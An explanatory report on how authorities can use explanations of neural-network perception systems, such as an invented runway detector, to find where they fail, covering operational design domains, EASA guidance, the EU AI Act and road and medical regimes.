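# Using explanations to find where a perception system works and where it fails, as evidence for approval

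## What an authority has to find out about a perception system

A perception system in a car, drone or aircraft turns data from a camera or another sensor into a description of its surroundings, such as "runway here" or "pedestrian ahead". Most recent ones contain a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of parameters. A training procedure adjusts these parameters using example images that people have labelled with the right answers. Nobody writes down the rule that the trained network uses to tell a runway from a motorway. Its designers often know little more than how they trained it and how often it gets their test images right.

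In civil aviation, a manufacturer may not put an aircraft into service until a public body, the authority, has judged it safe. The applicant is the body that asks for approval, and a certifier checks conformity for the authority or against a standard. The applicant often presents its argument as an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

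With perception systems, the difficulty lies in the stated environment. An applicant will claim only that a landing camera works under certain operating conditions, such as daylight and good visibility. These conditions make up the declared domain, which standards call an operational design domain (ODD). The actual domain is the set of conditions in which the system performs as required. An authority has to find out whether the actual domain includes all of the declared domain and, if it doesn't, which declared conditions fall outside it and with what consequences.

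Explanations are one possible source of evidence on this. An explanation here is a representation of what made a system produce an output, such as a heatmap laid over the image, a score for a concept, a rule, or an altered image that changes the answer. Its faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the system computes. Someone who knows why a detector works on the tested images may be able to predict where it will fail. For example, if the detector's output depends on the approach lights in front of the runway, it may fail on runways without them. A cue like this, which predicts the right answer in the collected data but not throughout the declared domain, is called a shortcut.

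### Failure with nothing broken

Aviation safety analysis has long dealt with two causes of equipment failure, broken hardware and software bugs. *Challenges in the Certification of Computer Vision-Based Systems for Civil Aeronautics* (Boniol, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues, 2020), from the French aerospace research centre ONERA, argues that computer vision requires a third category, "algorithm associated hazards". These are ambiguous situations, inside or outside the algorithm, in which it cannot behave correctly even though every component works and the code has no bug. For example, an object detector can fail on an overexposed image. A visual odometer, which estimates the camera's own motion from successive images, can be wrong when a group of objects all move the same way, much as a passenger in a standing train feels it move when the neighbouring train pulls out. An internal cause is random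 sampling, which some vision algorithms use to save computing time and which occasionally leads them to a wrong solution.

These hazards depend on the algorithm as well as on the weather, so a safety engineer cannot list them from knowledge of airports alone. The CV-HAZOP checklist contains more than 900 hazards for computer vision in general. Boniol and colleagues find it useful but note that it does not fully describe the moving, changing surroundings of a system on board a vehicle. A generic list also cannot show which hazards will cause errors in a particular trained network.

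The worked example is an aircraft that taxis by camera. The worst outcome is a wrong position that goes unnoticed, because the aircraft could then hit a vehicle or a person. This outcome is classed as "hazardous", which in aviation practice sets a limit of 10^-7 per flight hour. The example design has two vision components, the odometer and a scene interpreter that uses a neural network to find signs and obstacles. The assumed limit for each is 10^-4 undetected wrong outputs per flight hour, and no common failure may lead to undetected errors in both.

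Much depends on that last requirement. If the two components erred independently, the chance of both erring in the same hour would be about 10^-4 × 10^-4 = 10^-8, a tenth of the limit. But in the ONERA design both components take images from the same left camera, so low sun in that lens could spoil both outputs at once without any part failing.

A system can fail even when all its parts are working, as a fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, showed on the night of 18 March 2018. A test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The NTSB, the United States' transport accident investigator, found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car, and the driving system had reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classed her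 as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a vehicle again, and later as a bicycle. At each change it dropped the record of her earlier positions, so it kept predicting that she would stay put or travel along the neighbouring lane. It never classed her as a pedestrian, because its design made no allowance for people who cross away from crosswalks. The collision happened within the conditions Uber had set for its tests, which allowed darkness, dry roads and speeds up to 45 mph on mapped routes, and on a route its cars had driven about 50,000 times.

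The case supports only limited conclusions about perception systems. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road while she was distracted by her phone, and lists Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors. The missing allowance for jaywalkers was also a human design decision rather than an obscure weakness of a trained network, and a careful review of requirements might have caught it. The lesson for other perception systems is that 50,000 uneventful trips gave poor protection against a situation the designers had left out.

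### A runway detector

In an invented example, an applicant seeks approval for a camera that detects the runway during a landing approach. The applicant describes the declared domain by five conditions, called attributes: distance to the runway (four bands), sun elevation (three), visibility (three), surface (dry or wet) and markings (fresh or worn). A cell is one combination of attribute values, such as the nearest distance band with low sun, medium visibility, a wet surface and worn markings. There are 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 144 cells.

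The target is fewer than 10^-4 undetected wrong outputs per flight hour, the figure Boniol and colleagues assume for a vision component. They assume it for taxiing, and only to illustrate the method, so a real landing function could well face a stricter target. Whether an error is detected matters because the crew can break off the approach if a detector reports "no runway found" in haze, but they get no such warning if it places the runway on a parallel taxiway with a high confidence score.

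An average can meet this target while part of the domain is dangerous. Let p be the share of flight hours spent in a cell and r the rate of undetected wrong outputs per hour in that cell. The overall rate is the sum of p × r over all cells. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the detector errs at a rate of 10^-5 per hour almost everywhere, but at 0.05 per hour when low sun shines on a wet runway, and that this combination makes up one thousandth of flight hours. The overall rate is about 6 × 10^-5, so the detector meets the target. If an airline then uses it at a northern coastal airport where the combination makes up a tenth of flight hours, the rate there is about 5 × 10^-3, fifty times the target, although the detector has not changed. An authority that sees only the average cannot tell that low sun on a wet runway is a failure region, which is a part of the domain, described by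 attributes, where failures are much more frequent than elsewhere.

### Two questions about the domain

With conventional software, the applicant writes down what the program must do and then shows that it does it. Boniol and colleagues observe that a complete written specification is almost impossible for a learned perception function because there are so many possible images. Engineers instead specify the function by example, collecting pairs of inputs and desired outputs. This dataset has to represent both what the system will encounter and what it should output.

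According to the ONERA article, defining a domain through a dataset raises two questions: how to tell whether the system will process a given input correctly, and how to describe the set of inputs that it does process correctly.

The question about a given input is whether the detector will get it right, and it comes up in flight for each image, such as one with the sun just above the threshold. Engineers try to answer it with uncertainty scores, which flag an image that fits more than one answer, and with novelty detectors, which flag an image unlike anything in the training data. In 2020 Boniol and colleagues found it hard to tell whether novelty detection was good enough for online safety, because researchers mostly tested it by mixing one academic dataset into another. Even if a monitor rejected every bad image, engineers might still be unable to say in advance which airports or seasons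 would produce them.

To approve the detector, an authority has to write down the conditions under which crews may use it, and an airline has to know before departure whether the planned landing falls within them. A list of 100,000 test images marked right or wrong does not supply these conditions, even if every mark is accurate. Somebody has to find what the failures have in common and describe it in terms that a crew can check.

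Engineers usually have data that were not collected for that purpose. Boniol and colleagues point out that collection tends to be opportunistic and that most public datasets exist to rank algorithms against each other. KITTI, a well-known set of driving recordings, has improved navigation in what they describe as a Western midsize town. But engineers cannot use it to show that an algorithm will behave correctly elsewhere, or even in the same streets under other conditions, because nobody worked systematically through the hazards when building it.

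### The declared domain and the actual one

Several standards for autonomous systems are moving towards having the applicant describe the domain more carefully, with more attributes and finer bands, and test all of it. *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024), a short position paper, argues that this can make matters worse.

Ryan and McDermid accept that a written domain works for ordinary equipment. Engineers design a part for a temperature range, a simple sensor shows when the temperature leaves that range, and a human operator who sees the world much as the designers do will notice trouble and act. In their view, an autonomous system that relies on machine learning lacks these safeguards. The network has no understanding of its context, and its performance remains very uncertain even in the domain it was built for. The people who write the domain think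 in terms of rain, fog and road layout, while the network receives arrays of numbers. Conditions that are hard for people may not be hard for the network, and vice versa. Ryan and McDermid give the example of street art on a building that YOLO v5, an object detector, labelled as a bus.

The false confidence they warn of arises because human categories shape the domain description, which then shapes both the training data and the tests, so the results look complete when measured against that description. Our invented applicant could pass the tests in all 144 cells and still have a detector that fails wherever a freshly painted taxiway runs beside the runway, because none of the five attributes covers taxiways. According to Ryan and McDermid, adding more edge cases and data would at best close a few more gaps, at a cost that may be out of proportion to the benefit.

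In their alternative, engineers design the network for the declared domain, which is based on the human description. They then analyze the trained network to find its actual domain, and give the safety analysts the gaps between the two. The analysts first look for protection elsewhere in the system. Retraining is reserved for a serious gap that nothing else can mitigate more effectively, partly because a retrained network may have a different actual domain, which would need further analysis. During operation, monitors would check for departures from the actual domain, and someone would have to decide how long a departure the system can tolerate.

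Ryan and McDermid report no experiment and admit that they are "unsure how feasible such an approach would be". Their diagnosis is more convincing than their remedy, though the Tempe collision supports it a little less well than they suggest, because much of that failure came from rules that people had written. The hard step in the remedy, as they acknowledge, is translating the network's internal model back into an approximation of the real world that safety analysts can use. Without that translation, an authority gains little. It can impose a condition on wet runways or sun elevation because crews can see that a runway is wet and calculate the sun's elevation. If the true boundary follows a pattern of pixel values that matches nothing a crew can observe, no operating condition will express it, and the applicant must either shrink the declared domain by a wide margin or depend on a monitor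 in flight. The human description therefore remains necessary even if Ryan and McDermid are entirely right about its weakness.

### Where explanations enter

Boniol and colleagues came to explanations because the existing standard for airborne software, DO-178C, fits neural networks badly. Among other things the standard requires engineers to trace every requirement to the code that implements it and back again, and in a network nobody can point to the part that detects the runway and the part that detects other aircraft. They turned instead to the Overarching Properties, a newer framework from a group that included the European and American authorities. It asks whether the applicant has defined the intended behaviour correctly, whether the implementation matches it, and whether any surplus parts are harmless. From this they developed five objectives for computer vision:

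1. Describe the intended behaviour and the usage domain completely. For a learned system this means showing that the dataset samples the real world tightly enough to miss no significant situation.
2. Identify the hazards, including those that come from the algorithm's own weaknesses, and build benchmarks that contain them.
3. Keep the system safe at run time, with functions that detect bad operation and limit its effects.
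4. Show that the algorithm satisfies its requirements and does nothing else that safety forbids. Stability under small changes to the image belongs here.
5. Demonstrate to users and authorities that the algorithm is doing the right thing. The keyword for this objective is explainability.

The fifth has less basis in existing certification practice than the rest. Boniol and colleagues acknowledge that it comes from neither the current standards nor the Overarching Properties, and that explainability is not a usual certification objective. They include it mainly because a user may misread an unexplained output and act wrongly.

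Boniol and colleagues mention two uses of explanations for authorities. An authority can check explanations in specific cases to verify that everything is right. It can also have the aircraft record explanations for analysis after a failure, since an explanation usually takes up less space than the network's full internal state and may still contain the informative part. Both uses are sensible but modest. Checking specific cases helps assess whether the detector handled those inputs for good reasons, and recordings help after a failure, but neither describes the set of inputs that the detector handles correctly. Using explanations to find a domain boundary is more ambitious, and closer to the first two objectives than to the fifth. It also depends more on how faithful the explanations are, a problem that Boniol and colleagues leave unsolved.

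### Who needs an explanation, and for what

They also leave open who should be able to understand the explanations. Omeiza and Kunze's guidance for the automotive sector, in *Explainability*, sorts the people concerned into three classes: end-users (passengers, pedestrians and others on the road); developers and technicians, who build and repair the vehicle; and regulators, system auditors, accident investigators and insurers. The transparency standard IEEE P7001 divides people more finely. It puts safety certifiers in their own group, separate from accident investigators and from lawyers and expert witnesses, according to *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025).

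A passenger wants an immediate, plain explanation of why the vehicle just braked. Omeiza and Kunze report that work on autonomous driving has mostly assessed explanations through user studies, which measure qualities such as trust and intelligibility, while tests of faithfulness need quantitative methods. In one user study they describe, only the people who heard why the vehicle had not done something else made more positive comments about trust afterwards. A rise in trust is of little use to a certifier, because an explanation that reassures people about a faulty detector would score well on trust and do harm.

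Developers want explanations they can act on. According to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), researchers and data scientists use explanations during development to refine their models and typically put technical performance first. Rough explanations are good enough for this because developers can test them. If a heatmap suggests that the runway detector depends on approach lights, the developer retrains it with the lights masked and measures the result, losing an afternoon if the heatmap was wrong.

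A certifier cannot work that way, because the product is finished and the decision covers thousands of landings that nobody has tested. The certifier needs a general statement of the system's limits and grounds for believing it. Winikoff and colleagues distinguish explanations of a single output from explanations of how the system works and how well, including the contexts in which nobody should use it. They cite interviews by Hoffman and colleagues in which people wanted to know a system's assumptions, bounding conditions and limitations, and valued edge cases as a way to understand them. Winikoff and colleagues also want every explanation to come with reasons for thinking it reliable, since an invented one may be worse than none. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, add that developers must explain the decisions they made during development.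 For the runway detector, the applicant would have to explain why it chose those five attributes and left out taxiways.

After an accident, investigators need a record. *IEEE P7001*, a paper on the draft standard, calls for event data recorders like those in aircraft. The ONERA proposal to log explanations would add to the data these recorders hold.

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) uses a hypothetical rover patrolling a nuclear waste store to show how an operator's questions differ from an inspector's. The operator asks why the rover went to waypoint C instead of waypoint B. A nuclear inspector asks why it *cannot* go to waypoint X, which is too close to a storage drum. To answer the inspector, the software tests the forbidden instruction without carrying it out and reports which rule stopped it. Luckcuck and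 colleagues had not yet implemented the design, but it is easy to see how it could work, because the rover's decisions come from explicit beliefs and plans that a program can read back. They limit neural networks to narrower jobs such as classifying images. A runway detector does one of these narrower jobs. It has no stored rule about low sun on wet asphalt to read back, so the applicant has to infer the limit from the detector's behaviour and internal computations.

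## What approval rules ask about the operating domain and about explanations

European aviation law does not yet contain detailed requirements for machine learning. For now, a runway detector must meet the same general airworthiness rule as any other instrument, which requires it to perform as intended under the aircraft's operating and environmental conditions. So far, only guidance and proposals cover how to show this for a trained network and what to explain about the network. The most detailed of these come from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft designs for the EU.

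### EASA's guidance on the domain

In March 2024 EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. It consists mainly of numbered objectives, many with an "anticipated means of compliance", a rough description of what would satisfy the objective. EASA calls the objectives usable but neither definitive nor detailed, and they are not generally binding. But in a particular project, EASA may refer to them through a Certification Review Item, a document that records how EASA and the applicant will handle an issue the existing rules do not settle. An applicant may therefore have to address the objectives well before they become law.

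Level 1 systems give a person information or help them make a decision. Level 2 systems can also make and carry out decisions under the person's full oversight. The paper covers only models that stop learning before approval.

Aircraft makers already write down operating conditions, but EASA thinks they don't do so formally enough for a system that learns from data. Under Objective CO-04, the applicant defines an operational domain (OD) for the whole system. The OD is part of a concept of operations, which describes who uses the system, for which tasks and within what limits. It covers conditions such as geography and weather, and records where the acceptable range of one condition depends on the value of another. The accompanying scenarios must include some in which the system does not perform as expected.

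The engineers who collect training images need more detail than the OD provides. EASA reserves the term operational design domain (ODD) for a second, more detailed description of only the "AI/ML constituent", the part of the system that contains the trained model. An OD might specify daylight and a visibility of at least 5 km. The ODD adds conditions that arise in the camera, such as brightness, contrast or blur from vibration.

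A parameter's range can be narrower in the ODD than in the OD if the model meets its requirements in only part of the OD. In exceptional cases it can be wider, if that improves the model's performance. Engineers may revise the ODD several times during development and stop once the model performs as required. The applicant can therefore fit the ODD to what the trained network does, which is closer to what Ryan and McDermid want than their criticism of standards suggests. However, engineers can adjust only the parameters that someone has already identified.

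### From one objective to a submitted document

Objective DA-03 is a good one to follow through to the paperwork. It has the applicant define the parameters of the ODD and trace them to the corresponding OD parameters "when applicable". Our invented applicant would start from the conditions in its concept of operations, give each a row, and add rows for the camera. The result is a table in the requirements document for the AI/ML constituent. An extract could look like this, with every value invented:

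| Parameter | Range in the OD | Range in the ODD | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun elevation | 0° to 90° | 6° to 90° | Detector misses its target below 6°; the system then withholds its output |
| Visibility | 5 km or more | 3 km or more | Training on hazier images improves results at 5 km |
| Distance to runway | Up to 6 km | Up to 6 km, but only 4 km if visibility is below 8 km | Range depends on visibility |
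| Markings | Fresh or worn | Fresh or worn, with reference photographs | None; the photographs define "worn" |
| Image brightness | No entry | 40 to 220 on a scale of 0 to 255 | Property of the camera image |

The brightness row does not trace back to anything in the OD. EASA calls such a requirement "derived", and Objectives DA-08 and DA-09 require the applicant to document that it has validated each one, passed it to the safety assessment and determined its effect there. This step deserves an authority's attention because a limit on brightness means nothing to a crew, so someone has to work out which approaches would break it and what the aircraft does when that happens.

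Under Objective DA-07, experts in the affected system and in the development of the constituent then review whether the parameters, ranges and dependencies are correct and complete. Much of the remaining work follows the table. Engineers collect data according to it (DM-01) and check the datasets against it for completeness (DM-07). They also build a monitor that checks in flight whether the inputs stay within the ODD, in range and in distribution (EXP-05).

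A gap in the table, such as the lack of a row for parallel taxiways, is therefore repeated in the data, the tests and the monitor. The main safeguard is the expert review, but the experts think in the same human categories that Ryan and McDermid distrust. EASA recognises part of the problem in its guidance on representative data, noting that nobody can codify every possible background in an image and that checks on parameters such as altitude or brightness may be too shallow for images. It suggests adding techniques that work on the images themselves, including a "distribution discriminator", a function that estimates how likely a dataset is to belong to the intended distribution.

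EASA tried its objectives on a real product, a visual landing system from the Swiss company Daedalean. The system uses a camera on the aircraft's nose to find hard-surface runways in daylight and good weather, and shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path. For DA-03, the published answer lists six main OD parameters (altitude, glide slope, lateral deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather) and two for the ODD, brightness and contrast. It gives no ranges or dependencies and refers to a report by the American authority, the FAA, for details. The list omits surface condition, markings and neighbouring taxiways, although EASA says it covers only the main parameters. EASA also says that the underlying projects did not explicitly capture complete requirements, which a real assessment would need. The example shows that an applicant can answer the objective,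 but not how complete an answer must be before an authority should accept it.

Under EASA's anticipated means of compliance for DA-03, the parameter definitions should come from relevant industry standards. The obvious candidate is ARP6983/ED-324, a joint project of two standards bodies, SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe. In Issue 02, the joint group was still working on the standard, and EASA expected to refine its own means of compliance as the group progressed. The lack of detail affects developers who use EASA's framework. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper in the German Aerospace Center's repository, identifies defining the OD and the ODD, and keeping them traceable to the network itself, as a key remaining difficulty for them.

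### What applicants must explain, and to whom

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. It uses the term "development and post-operation explainability" for the detailed insight into the model that engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators need, and "operational explainability" for the information that pilots, air traffic controllers and other users need for the task they are doing.

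EASA's reasons for wanting the detailed kind of explanation include finding the model's boundaries and letting people identify and explain poor performance in some areas of the input space. These go further than the two uses that Boniol and colleagues proposed. This is the closest European aviation guidance comes to requiring the use of explanations to find where a detector stops working.

The objectives are more modest. The applicant identifies who needs explanations (EXP-01), characterises what each group needs (EXP-02), and identifies and documents methods that meet those needs (EXP-03). At a minimum, the explanations should strengthen the link between input and output, help to detect remaining bias, and provide evidence that there is no unintended behaviour. This list does not include locating the limits of the operating domain, though an applicant could reasonably place that under unintended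 behaviour.

EXP-03 is worded broadly enough that an applicant could answer it by naming saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the pixels that influenced an output, and stating which need they serve. Nothing in EXP-01 to EXP-09 requires the applicant to measure whether the maps are faithful to what the network computes, or to report any limits found by using them. An authority could object that an unfaithful map satisfies no need, and the word "reliable" in EASA's definition would support that objection, but the authority would have to supply its own test of faithfulness.

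The methods that EASA mentions come from *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and Daedalean. Some explain the model as a whole, for example by finding the inputs that most strongly activate parts of it. Others, such as saliency maps, explain a single output. Cima and colleagues did the work between July 2020 and May 2021, and part of their task was to identify gaps in the assurance process that such techniques could fill, "if any". EASA now calls the list illustrative and expects better techniques to emerge from research. A method's presence on the list is not evidence that it works for a runway detector.

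Explanations also depend on ordinary evidence. EASA uses the term learning assurance for the planned, systematic work of showing that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs adequately on new data and under disturbance. It considers explainability impractical without the confidence this work gives, but accepts that learning assurance alone may not make the inner design of a neural network transparent enough. So an applicant must provide test results, not just heatmaps, and must still meet EXP-01 to EXP-03 when those results are good.

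Six of the nine objectives under this heading are mainly about monitoring and recording, and have little to do with explanation in the everyday sense. The system must report how confident it is in its output (EXP-04) and monitor its inputs, outputs and confidence against specified limits (EXP-05 to EXP-07). The monitoring results must be recorded (EXP-08), and the applicant must provide the means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards (EXP-09). For an accident investigation, the data must be sufficient to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, and must be kept in crashworthy memory if the system is airborne.

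The explanations the crew needs depend on the system's level. EASA classes the Daedalean system as Level 1A because it only adds information and suggests no decision. At this level, EASA sees no need for new kinds of explanation beyond existing rules for flight deck design. It does see a need from Level 1B upwards, where the system supports or makes decisions. Development explainability applies at every level, and the effort required depends mainly on how critical the system is. A camera that only displays the runway could therefore need no special explanation for the pilot but a thorough one for the authority, especially as EASA assumes that the Daedalean system can contribute to failure conditions up to "Hazardous". Linking the camera to an autopilot would probably raise it to Level 2 or higher, which would change what the pilot needs explained.

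### The 2025 proposal and its follow-up

EASA is now turning this guidance into rules. Its terms of reference for the task, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, name Issue 02 as the basis. They divide the work into a general framework, accompanying generic means of compliance and guidance, and adaptations of the rules for individual areas of aviation, including initial airworthiness.

On 10 November 2025 EASA published the first result, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) describes it as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, with acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. According to Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation*, the proposal covers systems that learn from data, gives guidance on assurance, human factors and ethics, and aims for systems that are "both technically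 reliable and operationally understandable". The consultation was to last three months.

A flight school's head of training, quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, says the operational domain is among the proposal's main subjects. The same article reports that ECA, which represents European pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decision-making. Read strictly, this would rule out most deep neural networks, including a runway detector. EASA says in Issue 02 that it aims only to open the black box "as much as practicable". If the final specifications keep that approach, authorities will have to judge how much insight is enough for a given risk.

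Bailey also reports that EASA plans a second NPA in 2026 to carry the general framework into the regulations for each area of aviation. This step matters for the runway detector because an applicant for an airborne instrument works under the airworthiness rules. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) listed NPA 2025-07 among its recent work but did not list a second notice. It also listed Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which was published on 3 June 2026 and open for comments until 12 August. Proposed Issue 03 extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, to symbolic AI, and to Level 3 systems that may operate without a person present. These additions matter little for a supervised runway detector at Level 1, so its applicant is still most likely to work from Issue 02.

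In the September paper, EASA also suggests questions for authorities to ask applicants early on, including where the boundaries of the intended domain lie, what the system should not be used for, and whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions. In these questions, EASA mentions explanations only in connection with the human role, alongside alerts and training. Elsewhere in the paper, it describes transparency as information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's limitations and assumptions. An authority that wants explanations as evidence of a boundary will have to ask for them itself, but it can cite that description in support.

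### The AI Act behind the proposal

EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as a response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. That section contains the requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, and three of its articles are relevant to domain limits and explanations.

Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market. Annex IV requires this documentation to describe the system's capabilities and limitations, including its expected accuracy for the intended purpose and foreseeable unintended outcomes. Under Article 13, the instructions for organisations that use the system must state its tested level of accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. Where applicable, they must also describe how the system can provide information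 relevant to explaining its output. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and the provider must declare the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions.

The clause on circumstances that affect accuracy comes closest to a duty to disclose a failure region. If the runway detector's applicant knew that low sun on a wet runway raised the error rate, that would belong in the instructions. The clause covers foreseeable circumstances as well as known ones, but the word "known" weakens it because an applicant that has looked less carefully for failures will have fewer to disclose. The requirement to explain outputs is looser still, since it applies only "where applicable" and contains no test of faithfulness.

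These articles do not apply directly to aircraft equipment or cars, which the Act leaves to their own approval systems. Instead, Article 108 changes the EU's basic aviation regulation to require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts rules on AI safety components, and Articles 107 and 109 do the same for vehicle type approval. The applicant would therefore face the substance of Articles 11, 13 and 15 in whatever rules result from EASA's proposal.

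*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for systems that the Act covers directly. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Neither date by itself creates a duty for the runway detector.

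### Road vehicles and medical imaging

Road law is ahead of aviation law in that its binding rules on automated driving already use the operational design domain. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, mainly on motorways. The manufacturer declares the conditions in which the system works, and the system must recognise when it is about to leave them and ask the driver to take over. Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles, which may have no driver to ask, so the vehicle must be able to bring itself to a safe stop. Under both, the approval authority or its technical service examines the manufacturer's safety documentation and tests the system. The vehicle also records data for later analysis. The evidence about the domain consists of documents, scenarios and test drives, and neither regulation requires explanations of a neural network's outputs for approval.

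Voluntary standards address the reasons for failure in more detail. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, as in the Tempe collision. Manufacturers who follow it look for the conditions that trigger such hazards, reduce the known hazardous scenarios, and argue that the remaining unknown ones are rare enough. Under ISO 21448, interpretability analysis of a learned model is one possible validation criterion, so the manufacturer decides whether to use it. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles, including requirements for datasets and an argument that the AI part is safe enough. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case, another name for an assurance case. The manufacturer defines the ODD, argues that the product is acceptably safe within it, and addresses departures from it. An independent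 assessor then examines the argument. UL 4600 does not prescribe an explanation method, but a manufacturer who uses explanations as evidence has to defend them like any other evidence.

In medical imaging, the operating domain is a population of patients and scans rather than a stretch of airspace or road. Under the EU's medical device regulation, (EU) 2017/745, the manufacturer of software that marks suspected tumours on scans must state its intended purpose, including the patient groups, the indications and the contraindications (cases in which doctors should not use it), and must support its claims with a clinical evaluation. The regulation does not explicitly require an explanation of individual outputs. A radiologist can usually examine the same scan and disagree with the software, and often has minutes to do so, while a pilot on final approach may have seconds. An applicant in aviation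 could borrow the practice of listing contraindications by publishing the conditions in which nobody should rely on the detector.

The table groups the regimes by legal force.

| Regime | Domain evidence | Explanation evidence | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General EU airworthiness rules | Equipment performs as intended in the aircraft's operating and environmental conditions | None specific to learned models | Binding |
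| UN Regulation No. 157; Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | Declared ODD, behaviour at its limits, documentation and tests | None for a network's outputs; recorded driving data | Binding for the vehicles they cover |
| EU medical device regulation | Intended purpose, patient groups, contraindications, clinical evaluation | No explicit duty to explain an output | Binding |
| AI Act, Articles 11, 13 and 15 | Documented limitations; accuracy and the circumstances that affect it | Information relevant to explaining outputs, where applicable | In force; high-risk duties apply from December 2027 or August 2028; reaches aviation and vehicles through their own laws |
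| NPA 2025-07 | Operational domain among its subjects; based on Issue 02 | Aims at "operationally understandable" systems | Proposal |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | OD, ODD, tracing between them, complete and representative data, monitoring in flight | Documented methods for engineers and authorities; explanations for users from Level 1B | Guidance; EASA may refer to it in a certification project |
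| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Expected to supply detail for EASA's objectives | Expected to supply detail for EASA's objectives | Industry standard; under work when EASA issued its guidance in March 2024 |
| ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 | Triggering conditions, dataset requirements, a safety argument for the ODD | Optional; interpretability analysis is a possible criterion under ISO 21448 | Voluntary |

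## Describing the declared domain so that it can be tested

To test a detector throughout its declared domain, engineers must be able to tell whether any given landing lies inside it. "Good visibility" is too vague, because a pilot and a test engineer may disagree about which landings qualify. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) builds the description from statements that each compare one attribute with a value, such as "road type = motorway" or "speed < 60 km/h". At a given time and place, every attribute has a value, so each statement is either true or false. The vehicle is inside its domain when all the statements are true.

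### Attributes, ranges and dependencies

An applicant can begin with a taxonomy, a tree of attributes that others have already found relevant. For automated driving, the international standard is ISO 34503, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), which sets requirements for the tree and for the format of the finished description. It developed from the British specification PAS 1883, whose new edition, BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025), explains how to apply the ISO standard and adds examples. The tree's three main branches are scenery (everything fixed in place), environmental conditions (such as weather and light), and dynamic elements (including other road users and the vehicle itself).

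These branches also suit aircraft, but *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* rejects a single complete taxonomy for all aviation uses. Applicants fill in the branches from their own concept of operations, working through the surroundings layer by layer. For the part of the system that contains the trained model, they add a fourth branch for whatever the rest of the system does to the data. In the runway example, surface and markings belong to scenery, and sun elevation and visibility belong to the environment. Distance is a dynamic attribute because it depends on where the aircraft is. A camera setting that darkens the image would go in the fourth branch.

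A taxonomy helps people remember conditions, but someone still has to decide which of them affect this detector and where the limits lie. The first ranges usually come from the concept of operations, existing standards and experts. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) derives the attributes and their limits more strictly. It starts from hazards and traces each one back through causal chains and fault trees, which are diagrams of the combinations of causes that lead to an unwanted event. For the runway detector, the hazard might be a wrong runway position that nobody notices. One cause is glare that hides the near end of the runway, which requires a low sun and a reflective surface. The applicant then has to find the sun elevation at which glare begins, and the authority can dispute the reasoning behind that limit.

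Next, the applicant states the dependencies between attributes. In the invented example, the detector's permitted distance drops from 6 km to 4 km when visibility is below 8 km. Such rules are harder to write than ranges because any pair of attributes could have one, and five attributes make ten pairs.

### Conditions that are hard for the camera or the algorithm

Taxonomies for roads and airspace include little about the conditions that cause problems for a camera. The CV-HAZOP checklist was made to cover those conditions. It is based on hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), a standard safety procedure in which experts go through a system piece by piece and ask how each quantity could deviate from what they expect. *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) applies this procedure to a generic model of computer vision that runs from the light sources to the algorithm.

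The Austrian research institute AIT (2014) describes how analysts create the entries. They divide the system into "locations", define parameters for each location, and combine every parameter with a fixed set of guide words such as "no", "more" and "less". An annotated copy of the *CV-HAZOP Checklist* contains, for example, the location "light sources", the parameter "number" and the guide word "more". One entry is too much light, which overexposes the whole image. Another is too few shadows, which can confuse an algorithm that uses them. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that nine experts needed a year to work through the combinations.

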